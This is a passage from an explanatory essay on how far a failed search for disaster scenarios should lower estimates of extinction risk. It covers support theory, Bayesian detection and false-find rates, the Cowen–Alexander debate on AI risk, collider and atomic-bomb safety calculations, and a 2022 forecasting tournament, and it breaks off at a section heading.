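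Detail is still a poor reason to believe a scenario. Suppose a story about the end of the world has ten steps, each with an 80% chance of following from the one before. Each step sounds reasonable, but the chance that all ten happen is 0.8 to the tenth power, or about 11%. Repeating the story doesn't make it more likely either, but Slovic and colleagues point out that merely discussing a remote hazard can make it easier to imagine and so seem riskier, whatever the evidence. They cite the public debate over genetic engineering in the 1970s, in which the most frightening scenarios received the most publicity. Detail and repetition both raise the false-find rate, *f*.

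However, the improbability of one story is not evidence that the outcome is equally improbable. A reader who works out that the ten-step story has an 11% chance still doesn't know how likely routes with different steps are.

### Adding up many scenarios

Someone who worries about a risk may list a dozen routes to disaster, give each a small probability and add them up. The total is often much higher than the probability they would give if asked about the disaster directly. Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed support theory in 1994 to explain this effect. It holds that people judge descriptions of events rather than the events themselves, and that a description that spells out the possibilities brings more evidence to mind.

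In one study, students put the probability that a randomly chosen American who had died the previous year had died of natural causes at 58%. Other students gave separate figures for heart disease, cancer and other natural causes, which added up to 73%. For unnatural causes, the estimate was 32% as a whole, but 53% when students considered accidents, murder and other unnatural causes separately. More than 90% of deaths were in fact natural, so splitting up the causes made the estimate for natural causes more accurate and the one for unnatural causes less accurate. When a list of scenarios gives a higher total than a direct estimate, either figure could therefore be the more accurate one.

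The excess grows with the number of parts, as *The Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler* describes. It explains this with a model in which people estimate a probability by imagining a few cases and then pulling the result towards the middle:

estimate = (N × p + a) ÷ (N + 2a)

Here p is the probability that the person would reach after imagining an unlimited number of cases, N is the number they actually imagine, and a is the strength of the pull. Suppose N is 10, a is 1, and a project can fail in five ways, each with a probability of 2%. The estimate for each way is (0.2 + 1) ÷ 12, or 10%, so the five add up to 50%. The estimate for failure as a whole, which has a true probability of 10%, is (1 + 1) ÷ 12, or about 17%. The person slightly overestimates each rare possibility, so the total error grows as they list more of them.

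The excess disappears on average when there are only two options and they cover every possibility, such as "the project fails" and "the project does not fail". In the model, the pull raises one estimate and lowers the other by the same amount.

Working through scenarios can distort experts' judgments too. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock describes asking specialists to consider scenarios for the futures of countries such as Canada. After considering many branching possibilities, they gave probabilities that added up to more than 100%. The effect was strongest among the experts he calls foxes, who draw on many ideas and otherwise forecast better than those with one big theory. Their readiness to see how almost anything might happen became a weakness when they had to imagine many possibilities.

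With both the pruned diagram and the unpacked list, people give too little weight to whatever nobody has spelled out. This bias will tend to make a person who has thought of no scenarios underestimate a danger, and it may make a person who has thought of twenty overestimate it. Each has reason to doubt the other's estimate, but neither can use the bias to show that their own is right.

### What lengthens a list usefully

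Working alone for longer does not help much. When Gettys brought people back after a week to continue the parking problem, they produced more ideas, but mostly variations on the ones they already had. The average person added fewer than one new kind of solution. Time pressure, however, makes the search worse. *AI interventions as hypothesis cues* reviews research in which people in a hurry kept fewer possibilities in mind, and in which people's first ideas influenced what they looked for next.

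Gettys and colleagues showed the influence of a first idea with a puzzle about an unknown place that has unusual smells, opens only during business hours and gets mostly short visits. People who had first considered a bakery tended to suggest restaurants and flower shops, while those who had first considered a dump were more likely to think of chemical plants and sewage works. Someone whose first thought about AI is an army of robots may likewise spend the whole ten minutes on robots. When the researchers asked people to find an answer that fitted the facts "for another reason", the bias almost vanished among those who managed it.

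Pooling independent lists has better evidence behind it than any other method here. In the task about university majors, four people who talked together had a 42.7% chance of listing the right one, compared with 33.5% for one person. Combining the lists of four people who had worked separately raised the chance to 54%. The four who talked did only about as well as 1.8 people working separately. Adding more separate lists kept improving the result until there were between 15 and 20. A committee that begins with a discussion will therefore miss some possibilities that its members would have listed on their own.

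Reading a list compiled by others also helps, because people can recognise a good idea that they could not have recalled. Gettys's team built a computer program that suggested majors from the pooled answers of earlier participants. It raised the students' chance of listing the right major from 47.7% to 57.0%, and the advisers' from 50.6% to 60.3%. The program's suggestions alone did as well as a person using it.

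The course advisers did only slightly better than the students, which suggests that a second expert from the same field adds less than one would hope. Specialists from other fields are useful because they know different things. A vet might have supplied the missing knowledge in a search for something like HIV, and geologists knew about the old tsunamis near Fukushima. Individual ability also matters. In Gettys's experiments, people who scored exceptionally well on tests such as thinking of unusual uses for a coat hanger came close to the best possible performance, while general intelligence was only weakly related to success.

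The psychologist Gary Klein recommends a technique called the premortem, in which team members imagine that their project has already failed and each write down why. Klein cites a 1989 experiment by Deborah Mitchell, Russo and Nancy Pennington as evidence that this makes people 30% better at correctly identifying reasons for an outcome. But the experiment measured the number and kind of reasons people gave, not whether they were correct. The technique may still help, because it gives people permission to say what worries them. However, anybody told to explain how humanity died out will produce an explanation, whether or not a real path to extinction exists, and Gettys found that constructing an explanation has a lasting effect on how people see a problem. It would be fairer to have the same people also explain how everything turned out well.

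### The warning about mirror bacteria

A recent warning that mirror bacteria could be dangerous came from a much longer search. Many of the molecules in living things can exist in left-handed and right-handed forms, like a pair of gloves, and all known life uses the same form of each. Mirror bacteria would use the opposite forms. Nobody has made one, and doing so is probably at least a decade away.

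In December 2024, Kate Adamala and 37 colleagues warned in the *Science* paper *Confronting risks of mirror life* that mirror bacteria might evade many of the defences of people, animals and plants and spread widely in the environment. They published a technical report of about 300 pages alongside the paper, and recommended that nobody create mirror bacteria without strong evidence that they would be safe.

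Several of the authors, including Adamala, had wanted to build mirror cells, and the group wrote that they had been sceptical of the danger at first. Chemists knew how to make mirror molecules, immunologists knew how bodies recognise an infection, and ecologists knew what keeps ordinary bacteria in check. The group had to combine this knowledge to see how serious the danger might be, much as Molina and Rowland had combined two kinds of chemistry in 1974. A biologist who spent only an hour on the question might have thought of the danger and then reasonably dismissed it because they expected a mirror organism to find little to eat.

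A rough version of the scenario had already appeared in 2010, when the magazine *Wired* ran an article suggesting that mirror cells could "kill us all". Researchers went on working towards mirror cells for more than a decade. A layperson could have come across that rough version, but specialists needed months of work to turn it into one that other biologists took seriously.

This case cannot count as a hit, because the danger may not be real. Mirror bacteria might be too weak to survive outside a laboratory, and if everyone follows the recommendation, nobody will ever find out. But the case shows that a scenario experts consider plausible can remain undeveloped for years in a field full of clever people. A brief search in, say, 2015 would probably have found nothing.

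### Running a search and recording it

A failed search is much more informative if other people can see what it involved. The record of a typical ten-minute search would show that one person thought for ten minutes, consulted nobody and wrote nothing down. A better search might go as follows.

1. Define the outcome, for instance the death of every human by 2100. Before listing any scenarios, write down a probability that it happens and a probability that it does not, and make them add up to 100%.
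2. Have at least four people list scenarios separately, and pool the lists before anyone discusses them.
3. Ask each person to imagine that the outcome has happened and explain it, then to explain it again in a completely different way.
4. Go through the kinds of danger that experts often overlook. Slovic and colleagues name several, including human error, damage that builds up slowly, and a single event that disables several safeguards at once, as a fire did at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama.
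5. Show the pooled list to specialists from fields that nobody in the group knows well, and ask what is missing.
6. Keep the rejected scenarios, with the reason for rejecting each one and what would have to change for it to work. People had thought of many of the past catastrophes and wrongly set them aside.
7. Run the same search on a technology that everybody agrees is harmless. If the group finds an equally convincing route to disaster, its standard for "plausible" is too low.
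8. Record the hours spent, the people and fields consulted, the fields left out, and how many new kinds of scenario the last person added. If that person was still adding several, the list is far from complete.

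## How far a failed search should lower the probability

Someone who has looked for a route to extinction and found none needs three numbers to decide how far to change their estimate of the risk: the prior *p*, the detection rate *d* and the false-find rate *f*. Nobody knows these precisely for a speculative risk, but some popular conclusions are wrong whatever the numbers are.

Suppose 5% of 1,000 proposed dangers have a real path to extinction, so *p* is 5%. A searcher spends a short time on each danger. Her *d* is 0.2, and her *f* is 0 because she never mistakes an unsound scenario for a sound one.

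1. There is a real path for 50 of the dangers and none for the other 950.
2. She finds a scenario for 10 of the 50 and misses the other 40.
3. She finds nothing for the 950, correctly.
4. She has failed 990 times, and the danger was real in 40 of those cases, or 4.0%.

A thorough searcher with a *d* of 0.9 would miss only five of the 50. Five out of 955 failures is about 0.5%. With letters in place of the counts, the same steps give

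posterior = p(1 − d) ÷ [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

The top line is the chance that the danger is real and the search fails. The bottom line adds the chance that there is no danger and the search fails. It is often easier to work with odds, the chance that the danger is real divided by the chance that it is not:

odds after = odds before × (1 − d) ÷ (1 − f)

If *d* equals *f*, the multiplier is one and a failed search doesn't change the probability, however long it took. If *f* is higher than *d*, a failed search should raise the probability. For example, if *d* is 0.2 and *f* is 0.5, a probability of 5% rises to 7.8%.

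After a successful search, the probability is pd ÷ [pd + (1 − p)f]. A thorough searcher with a *d* of 0.9 may also find convincing scenarios for 60% of harmless technologies (*f* = 0.6). Of the 1,000 dangers, she finds scenarios for 45 real ones and 570 harmless ones, so finding a scenario raises the probability only from 5% to 7.3%.

| Search, starting from 5% | *d* | *f* | After finding nothing | After finding a scenario |
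|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hasty, no false finds | 0.2 | 0 | 4.0% | 100% |
| Thorough, no false finds | 0.9 | 0 | 0.5% | 100% |
| Hasty, few false finds | 0.2 | 0.02 | 4.1% | 34% |
| Thorough, many false finds | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.3% | 7.3% |
| Equal rates | 0.5 | 0.5 | 5% | 5% |

People who seldom find a scenario learn little when they fail and a lot when they succeed, while people who find one nearly everywhere learn a lot when they fail and little when they succeed. A sceptic can therefore consistently treat his own failed search as strong evidence and other people's scenarios as weak evidence, provided he thinks that searchers find scenarios for most harmless things too. But if he thinks scenarios are worthless as evidence, he cannot take comfort from failing to find one, because *d* then equals *f* and his failure is worthless as evidence too.

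The prior has to be an estimate made before the search. Many people who say "about 5%" chose a low figure because they already couldn't see how the catastrophe would happen. Their figure already reflects the failed search, so they should not lower it again for the same reason.

### The doctor's needle

Philosophers have argued over this inference for decades, mostly in disputes about God. William Rowe described a fawn that is burned in a forest fire and takes days to die. He argued that since we can see no good that would justify God in allowing this, there probably is none. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Skeptical Theism* calls this a "noseeum" inference, after a biting insect usually too small to see.

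Stephen Wykstra replied in 1984 that such an inference is legitimate only in some situations. Wykstra and Perrine (2012), in *Foundations of Skeptical Theism*, give the example of a doctor who drops a hypodermic needle, looks at it carefully, sees no viruses and prepares to use it. He would see none even if the needle were covered in them. Wykstra's condition, which he named CORNEA, is that people may treat an observation as strong evidence for a claim only if they can reasonably believe they would probably have observed something different if the claim were false.

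Wykstra and Perrine express this in terms of probability, requiring the chance of making the observation if the claim is false to be below one half. When the claim is that no path to extinction exists and the observation is a failed search, that chance is 1 − *d*. So *d* must be above 0.5, as it is for the thorough search above but not for the hasty one.

Passing is not enough to justify firm belief. Wykstra and Perrine call evidence strong if it could move someone from an open mind to a settled opinion, and they suggest 50% and 99% as rough figures for those two states. That is a 99-fold change in the odds, which would require a *d* of about 0.99 even with no false finds. A *d* of 0.9 would take an open-minded person only to 91% confidence that no path exists.

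A search that fails the condition can still be weak evidence. Wykstra and Perrine adapt an example from the philosopher Elliott Sober, in which a poker player glimpses that the next card is red. This doubles the probability that the card is the jack of hearts, from 1 in 52 to 1 in 26, but it is still probably a different card. Similarly, a hasty search that lowers the estimate of a risk from 5% to 4% is weak evidence against it.

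Another philosopher, Justin McBrayer, objects that the condition would forbid good reasoning. A man holds a lottery ticket without knowing whether it is the only one or one of a million. He learns that there are a million and rightly concludes that he will lose. But if he were going to win by luck, the lottery would still have a million tickets, so his evidence would be the same. Wykstra and Perrine answer that the condition is about probabilities, not what would happen in the most similar possible world. Suppose the man first thought the two lottery sizes equally likely. If he knew only that he had won, he should be almost certain that his was the only ticket, so a million tickets would be very improbable given a win. His reasoning therefore meets the condition.

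The slogan that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence, which Sober has also examined, is false, but it is a good approximation when *d* is tiny. If a fossil midway between two living species would be evidence that they share an ancestor, then by the formula the lack of one must count against it, though perhaps only slightly. Suppose diggers have a 2% chance of finding such a fossil if the species are related, and a 0.1% chance of finding something that looks like one if they are not. A find multiplies the odds of a common ancestor by 20, while a failure multiplies them by 0.98.

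In *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?*, Brewer observes that scientists who study the distant past argue from missing evidence even when they did not strongly expect to find any. He defends the practice because it gives them a framework for investigating related assumptions. Someone who fails to find a path to extinction could likewise use that failure to ask what a real path would have to be like to have escaped notice.

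People can also dismiss extinction risks by generalising that, because no danger we know of could kill everyone, no danger could. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares two gardeners whose hot peppers have never flowered in early spring. The gardener who has grown many kinds can reasonably conclude that no hot pepper flowers then, but the one who has grown only habaneros cannot. Known dangers are more like the habaneros, because they tend to be the ones that have already happened or that come easily to mind, rather than a random sample of all possible dangers.

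### When the detection rate falls

The value of *d* depends on both the searcher and the danger. A chemist might have a *d* of 0.8 for poisons in the water supply and 0.1 for weaknesses in the banking system, so a good record in one field is weak evidence of a good record in another. For fairly ordinary problems and a quick search, the laboratory experiments and the graded catastrophes suggest a *d* between 0.2 and 0.6. Even with a *d* of 0.6, a failed search lowers a 5% estimate only to 2.2% if *f* is 5%, and to 4.0% if *f* is 50%. A typical ten-minute dismissal therefore justifies cutting the estimate by about half at most.

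*d* is lower still if the danger depends on undiscovered science. A careful physicist in 1890, before the discovery of radioactivity, could not have worked out how an atomic bomb would get its energy. Adding more searchers does not help with dangers of this kind. Suppose half of all real paths depend on undiscovered science, and each person has a 40% chance of finding a path that does not, so each person's *d* is 0.2. If twenty people search separately and all fail, a 5% risk falls to 2.6%, and adding more people will not lower it further. Someone who wrongly treated the twenty failures as independent would calculate a risk of 0.06%.

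A failed search is also weaker evidence of safety when the opponent is cleverer than the searcher. Defenders of Wykstra's position say that we are as badly placed to understand God's plans as a baby is to understand its parents' plans. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes a novice chess player who knows that a grandmaster is trying to win but cannot see how each move helps. A novice playing the grandmaster would be foolish to feel safe just because he couldn't find a way he might lose, since the grandmaster can find winning lines that he can't.

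The chess analogy gives people who fear extinction less support than they sometimes suppose. The novice expects to lose because he knows the grandmaster is sitting opposite, wants to win and has beaten thousands of people like him. Someone who fears a superhuman adversary needs separate evidence that it will exist, will be hostile and will have the means to do harm. A low *d* keeps a failed search from lowering the probability much, but it isn't evidence for a higher one. If *d* and *f* are both zero, a 5% risk stays at 5%.

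A cleverer opponent does not always make *d* low. If the grandmaster has only a king left, the novice can be confident of not losing, because a lone king cannot give checkmate. That limit applies to every move the grandmaster could make, so the novice doesn't have to search through them. Searching for such limits can be reassuring even when searching for the opponent's plans is hopeless, provided the searcher is right about the rules.

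### Cowen's argument from radical uncertainty

Tyler Cowen has argued that nobody can search the future of AI well enough to draw conclusions in either direction. He posted the argument on his blog on 27 March 2023 as *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history*, and The Free Press later reprinted it as *There Is No Turning Back on AI* (2023). In the reprint, he reasons roughly as follows.

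1. Nobody has been good at predicting the long-term effects of radical new technologies, and AI is one.
2. So the right attitude is "radical agnosticism", in which "all specific scenarios are pretty unlikely", extinction among them.
3. Most living Americans have known only physical safety and slow technological change. That calm is ending whatever they decide about AI.
4. AI offers great benefits, may help against other dangers to humanity, and could prolong American power.
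5. So society should "take the plunge".

In *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, Scott Alexander argues that treating ignorance as a reason for reassurance is a mistake, which he calls the safe uncertainty fallacy. He says he had trouble finding a strong version of Cowen's case and offers three possible readings of it.

Cowen may mean that things very rarely kill all of humanity, so without strong evidence we should stay close to that low base rate. Alexander imagines astronomers spotting an alien starship, a hundred miles long, on its way to Earth. The situation could hardly be more uncertain, but nobody would conclude that the ship is harmless. Alexander says there is no base rate for alien starships or for machines more intelligent than people.

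Or Cowen may mean that extinction is only one of many possible outcomes. The aliens might be scientists, traders or missionaries, or they might have died long ago. If there are a hundred possible outcomes, perhaps each has a 1% chance. But anyone using this method can make the danger as small as they like by adding harmless outcomes, or raise it by adding deadly ones. Someone who lists ten ways for the aliens to kill everyone and one way for them to be friendly gets a 91% chance of extinction.

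Finally, Cowen may be relying on a rule that anything unproven has zero probability. Alexander replies that people without proof have to make a best guess, as they did early on about whether the new coronavirus spread between people. If there is no evidence that a drug cures cancer, it is reasonable to think it doesn't, but only because most things don't cure cancer.

Alexander put the chance that AI causes human extinction at 33%, so he too thought survival more likely. He complained that Cowen gave no number. Cowen's phrase "distant possibility" could mean 33% or 1%, and it lets a writer sound open-minded about a risk while telling readers not to worry about it.

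If nobody can foresee the effects of AI, then *d* and *f* are about equal, because people would find or fail to find scenarios for reasons unrelated to whether the danger is real. Cowen's remark that destruction is easier to describe than survival is a reason to think *f* is high, and it justifies some indifference to long chains of argument about doom. But if *d* equals *f*, the probability stays at the prior, and agnosticism about scenarios is no help in choosing the prior. Cowen and Alexander's disagreement is mostly about the prior, which neither of them derives.

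Step 2 also concludes too quickly that an outcome is unlikely because each scenario leading to it is unlikely. Suppose there are a hundred equally likely and very detailed futures, and everybody dies in twenty of them. Each future has only a 1% chance, but extinction has a 20% chance. Whether Cowen is right that extinction is unlikely depends on how many of the unforeseeable futures end in extinction.

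### The best defence of Cowen

Cowen is easier to defend if we read him as making two separate arguments. The first is that people should give little weight to elaborate predictions of doom, which is reasonable if *f* is high. The second is about what to do, and it does not depend on extinction being unlikely.

Cowen imagines a critic asking whether he would board a plane without knowing whether it could land safely. He replies that staying on the ground isn't safe either, because the world is about to become dangerous and unpredictable with or without AI, and people who refuse AI may face the upheaval without its benefits. He also thinks that if America waits, Chinese AI may come first, and he sees no prospect of an international agreement to prevent this. He still thinks AI could do harm, and he supports work on making AI systems do what people intend and has funded some of it.

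This version of the argument compares two risky courses, so it does not commit the safe uncertainty fallacy, and Alexander's reply barely applies to it. But the comparison still requires an estimate of how much AI raises the probability of extinction. The benefits of AI could easily justify an added risk of one in a million, but a slightly longer period of American leadership would hardly justify an added risk of one in three. Cowen's premise that the calm is ending also doesn't show that every speed of AI development is equally risky. Even if some risk is unavoidable, precautions could still reduce it.

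### Does total uncertainty mean 50%?

Alexander ends with the rule that someone who is totally uncertain about a statement, such as whether "bloxors" are "greeblic", should give it a probability of 50%. Anyone who gives a different figure has to make a specific case for it. The rule is appealing for a single question, because someone who doesn't know what the words mean has no reason to bet on yes rather than no.

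The rule fails when it is applied to several statements at once. Suppose someone knows nothing about whether a society will grow, shrink or stay the same size. The rule gives each outcome 50%, which adds up to 150%. Giving each a third obeys the laws of probability, but then "it will grow" no longer gets 50%. The result depends on how one divides up the possibilities. *On Having No Clue* argues that no division is neutral, because the only justification for choosing one is that its parts seem equally likely, which is what the division was supposed to establish.

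In the forum thread *Culture War Roundup for the week of January 15, 2024* (2024), one commenter discussing the rule imagined a hundred bloxors, each with an independent 50% chance of being greeblic. The chance that at least 70 are greeblic is then only about 0.004%, so someone who has no idea what either word means would be very confident that fewer than 70 are.

Another commenter suggested treating the proportion of greeblic bloxors as unknown. If every number from 0 to 100 is equally likely, each bloxor still has a 50% chance of being greeblic, and the chance that at least 70 are greeblic rises to 31%. This is more sensible, but it gives only a 1% chance that all hundred are greeblic, even though the person also knew nothing about that statement. According to the discussion, Alexander answered in a later post for subscribers that the rule covers only elementary statements, not compound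 ones. But someone who doesn't understand a statement can't tell whether it is elementary.

*Ignorance and Indifference* (Norton, 2008) argues that no set of probabilities can represent complete ignorance. Someone completely ignorant would believe A, B, and "A or B" to the same degree, *x*. If A and B cannot both be true, the laws of probability require that *x* = *x* + *x*, which holds only if *x* is zero. But giving every possibility a probability of zero rules them all out, which is incoherent and does not express ignorance.

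A more practical complaint in the forum thread is that a probability does not show how much evidence is behind it. Suppose two advisers each say a coin has a 66% chance of landing heads, and it lands tails. The one who had seen very few earlier flips might lower the estimate to 50%, while the one who had seen a hundred would lower it only to about 65%. Another commenter replied that this difference is irrelevant to someone who has to bet now. It does matter to someone deciding whether to keep looking, because a 4% estimate that rests on ten minutes' thought might change a great deal after a month of work.

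Alexander is right that radical uncertainty alone does not justify a figure of 1%, but it does not justify 50% either. People also know more about human extinction than about bloxors. They know what the words mean, roughly how many humans there are and where they live, and how rarely large catastrophes have happened. Alexander reached his own figure of 33% by thinking about the question for a long time, not by applying his rule.

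### When a dismissal is justified

A failed search can be very good evidence against a risk. Astronomers can search effectively for large asteroids because any asteroid that reaches Earth must first cross the sky they survey. They know their *d* fairly well because they can estimate how many large asteroids they have yet to find, and their *f* is close to zero because they can calculate whether an orbit will bring an asteroid to Earth. If *d* is 0.95, finding no asteroid on a collision course cuts the odds of an impact to a twentieth of what they were.

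A search for scenarios deserves similar trust if its members can show that they find real dangers of the kind in question. An airport can test its screeners by sending dummy weapons through the machine. The organisers of a search could likewise ask the team to review several designs, after outside experts have hidden serious faults in some of them. The share of hidden faults the team finds is a rough measure of *d*, and the share of sound designs it condemns is a rough measure of *f*. If *d* is 0.95 and *f* is 0.1, and the team then finds no path to catastrophe in a technology with a 5% prior, the risk falls to about 0.3%. A team member could then reasonably stop worrying, as long as the real danger would be about as easy to find as the hidden faults.

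Dismissing a single scenario takes much less evidence. Suppose someone thought a danger had a 1% chance of being real, then read a frightening story about it and raised the figure to 8%. If an engineer shows that one step in the story is physically impossible, the reader should return to about 1%, even if the engineer hasn't searched for other paths, because the story was the only reason for the increase. But refuting the story does little to reduce the original 1%.

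Some dangers are so improbable to begin with that nobody needs to search for ways they could happen. If a stranger warned that umbrellas were about to wipe out humanity, most people would rightly ignore him. Spending ten minutes trying to imagine how umbrellas could do it would add almost nothing to their confidence, which comes from the low prior probability.

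## Estimating and acting on a risk without precedent

A failed search can only adjust an existing estimate, and for a danger without precedent that estimate may be very uncertain. If the prior could be anywhere from 0.1% to 10%, a failed search that halves the odds still leaves a range of 0.05% to 5.3%. The uncertainty about the prior matters much more than the search. Scientists can sometimes narrow the range with a calculation. Where they cannot, people have asked forecasters to guess.

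### When the calculation may be wrong

Suppose a safety report calculates that an experiment has a one in a billion chance of destroying the world. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that this is the chance of disaster only if the report's argument is sound. If X is the catastrophe, A means that the argument is sound and ¬A means that it is flawed, then

P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|¬A)P(¬A)

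Here P(X|A), the figure in the report, is the chance of catastrophe if the argument is sound. In the example, the argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and if it is flawed, the catastrophe has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening.

1. The first term is 0.999 times one in a billion, or about one in a billion.
2. The second term is 1 in 1,000 times 1 in 1,000, or one in a million.
3. The total is just over one in a million, a thousand times the figure in the report.

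Nearly all the risk comes from the possibility of a mistake. Even if the report's probability for the catastrophe had been zero, the total risk would still be one in a million.

Putting the chance of a serious flaw in an argument at 1 in 1,000 is not pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if readers checked them all as closely as those in the best journals. Hospital staff get 1–2% of drug doses wrong, even though lives depend on getting them right. The theory behind an argument can also be wrong. Lord Kelvin, for example, calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old without accounting for heat from radioactivity, which nobody yet knew about.

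A mistake could also mean that the true risk is lower than the report's figure. That is a fair objection if the figure is 30%, but if it is one in a billion, the true risk can be lower by at most one in a billion.

P(X|¬A), the chance of catastrophe if the argument fails, is the hardest number to estimate. A flawed safety argument doesn't make something dangerous, just as an error in a proof that umbrellas are harmless would not make umbrellas dangerous. If this number is one in a million instead of one in a thousand, the total in the example falls to two in a billion. Using the formula therefore still requires something like a prior, which is a judgment of how dangerous the experiment would be if nobody could rely on the report.

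### The colliders

Ord and colleagues tested their method on the Large Hadron Collider, but their best example of a fragile argument concerns the older Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider at Brookhaven, in the United States. Some feared it might make a clump of "strange" matter that would convert the whole planet into more of the same. Physicists replied that cosmic rays cause similar collisions throughout space, yet stars are not being destroyed at a high rate. From this, one team calculated that the risk was at most two in a billion per year.

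The team's argument had around 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, more than a million times the limit. The collider had been running for five years when Tegmark and Bostrom published their objection to treating the Earth's survival as evidence of safety. Ord and colleagues count the reliance on that evidence as a proven flaw in the safety case. But if Thomas is right about the anthropic shadow, survival was good evidence and the objection may be mistaken.

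For the newer collider, the main fear was that it would produce black holes. In 2008 the physicists Giddings and Mangano answered it with three arguments, each of which matters only if the previous one fails:

1. Several theories imply that such tiny black holes would evaporate at once.
2. If they did not evaporate, they could be harmless in nature but dangerous in a collider only if they quickly lost their electric charge, and known physics suggests they could not.
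3. If they did lose it, they would either take longer than the Earth's natural lifetime to consume it, or cosmic rays would already have made black holes that destroyed dense old stars that astronomers can still see.

If each argument had an independent 1% chance of failing, the chance of all three failing would be one in a million. The arguments share some physics, so the real chance is probably higher, but relying on three is still much safer than relying on one.

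Ord and colleagues wanted more work done before anyone relied on the safety report. With 6.5 billion people then alive, if society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths (the number of deaths multiplied by their probability), the probability that the report's argument was flawed and a disaster occurred had to be below 1.5 in ten million. Even if the argument had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They thought it rash to assume so low a figure without a reason. A physicist could offer the rough reason that most speculative mechanisms turn out not to exist.

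The collider has since run for years without harm, but that would have been very likely even if the risk had been 1 in 1,000.

### Two bomb calculations

During the Second World War, American physicists worried that the heat of an atomic bomb might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. If each fusion released enough energy to cause another, the whole atmosphere would burn. Hans Bethe, a leading physicist on the project, recalls in Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* that he "didn't believe it from the first minute". He found unjustified assumptions in his colleague Edward Teller's calculations.

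Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin wrote up the case that a nuclear explosion would not ignite the atmosphere in a secret report dated 1946, a year after the first test. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei react with one another, so they made assumptions that exaggerated the danger, such as that the nuclei react in every energetic collision. Even under these assumptions, the burning air would lose energy faster than it gained it. Hot electrons would turn much of the energy into radiation, which would escape because air is transparent to it.

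Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, notes that the report mentions a "distant probability" of the reaction spreading in some more complicated way and recommends further work. In 1979 two physicists at the Livermore laboratory calculated that igniting the oceans would require a 20-million-megaton bomb and about 20 times as much deuterium (heavy hydrogen) as the oceans contain.

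The best-known number from this episode is much less reliable than the physics. In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck reported that Arthur Compton, a senior figure in the project, would have stopped the test if the chance of global catastrophe had been above three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower. Kent finds no basis for such a figure in the secret report. When he asked Bethe about it in 2000, Bethe replied through an intermediary that Compton had made the figure up and that it was "far, far too large".

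The second calculation underestimated the yield of Castle Bravo, a hydrogen bomb that the United States tested at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific on 1 March 1954. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago* says that the laboratory's scientists had predicted 6 to 7 megatons and that the bomb produced 15. The fallout spread over 7,000 square miles and irradiated islanders, American servicemen and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died.

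Ord and colleagues blame an incomplete model, writing that the designers overlooked the contribution of lithium-7, the more common form of lithium in the fuel. Popular books and the laboratory's own internal documents said the same for decades, but *Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project* (Bates and Chadwick, 2024) shows that this explanation is false. Bates and Chadwick recalculated the explosion with modern Los Alamos software and found that lithium-7 had added little to it. Colleagues at Livermore got similar results with different software. The old explanation was believable because, within months of the test, physicists had raised by more than sixfold their estimate of how readily lithium-7 produces tritium, a fusion fuel. Bates and Chadwick suspect that the designers misjudged how materials behave at extreme pressures and temperatures, but say the real reason may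 never be fully understood.

The two calculations left very different margins for error. The physicists who concluded that the atmosphere would survive had assumed close to the worst case for the reaction rate, so their conclusion would have held even if they had badly misjudged the rate. The Bravo prediction was a best guess, and the explosion was more than twice as large. Readers of a reassuring calculation should therefore ask how wrong its inputs could be before the conclusion changed.

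### What forecasters thought in 2022

Nobody can calculate the chance of extinction from physics when the outcome depends on what people or machines will do. The most elaborate attempt to estimate it by judgment was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants included experts on particular dangers and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions.

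| Median estimate, by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Global catastrophe | 20% | 9% |
| Human extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Human extinction from AI | 3% | 0.38% |

The first two rows come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023). The experts in the last row are AI specialists. All the figures reflect opinions from shortly before ChatGPT appeared, so they are no guide to what the same people would say now.

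The participants argued for months and could earn money by persuading others, but *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither side changed the other's views much. Some of the disagreement may come from who took part. About 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, where concern about extinction is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Half of the experts also dropped out, and those who stayed may not have been typical.

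The format of the question may also have affected the answers. In a separate survey of the public, respondents who answered in odds, such as "1 in 10,000", estimated extinction risks about a million times lower than those who answered in percentages. An employee of the institute, speaking personally, expected a smaller effect among the tournament's participants because they were more used to probabilities or had already thought about the subject. But nobody had tested this, and even a much smaller effect could account for the whole gap between the tournament's two groups.

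By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that the experts and the superforecasters were about equally accurate. Both groups underestimated progress in AI. On average, superforecasters gave a 9.7% probability to the results AI systems achieved on four tests, and experts gave 24.6%. Both groups also overestimated progress in green technology. The median superforecaster predicted that machines would capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the median expert predicted 0.60 million, but the actual amount was 0.01 million.

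Individual forecasters were no more accurate than simple rules that assumed either no change or a continuation of current trends. Taking the median of many forecasts improved accuracy considerably. But people who did well on the short-term questions did not give consistently higher or lower estimates of extinction than those who did badly, so the scores are no reason to prefer 6% to 1%, or the reverse. The surprises in AI are a reason to expect powerful systems sooner than these forecasters did, but being wrong about how fast a technology will improve does not make someone wrong about whether it will kill everyone.

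### Are such numbers any use?

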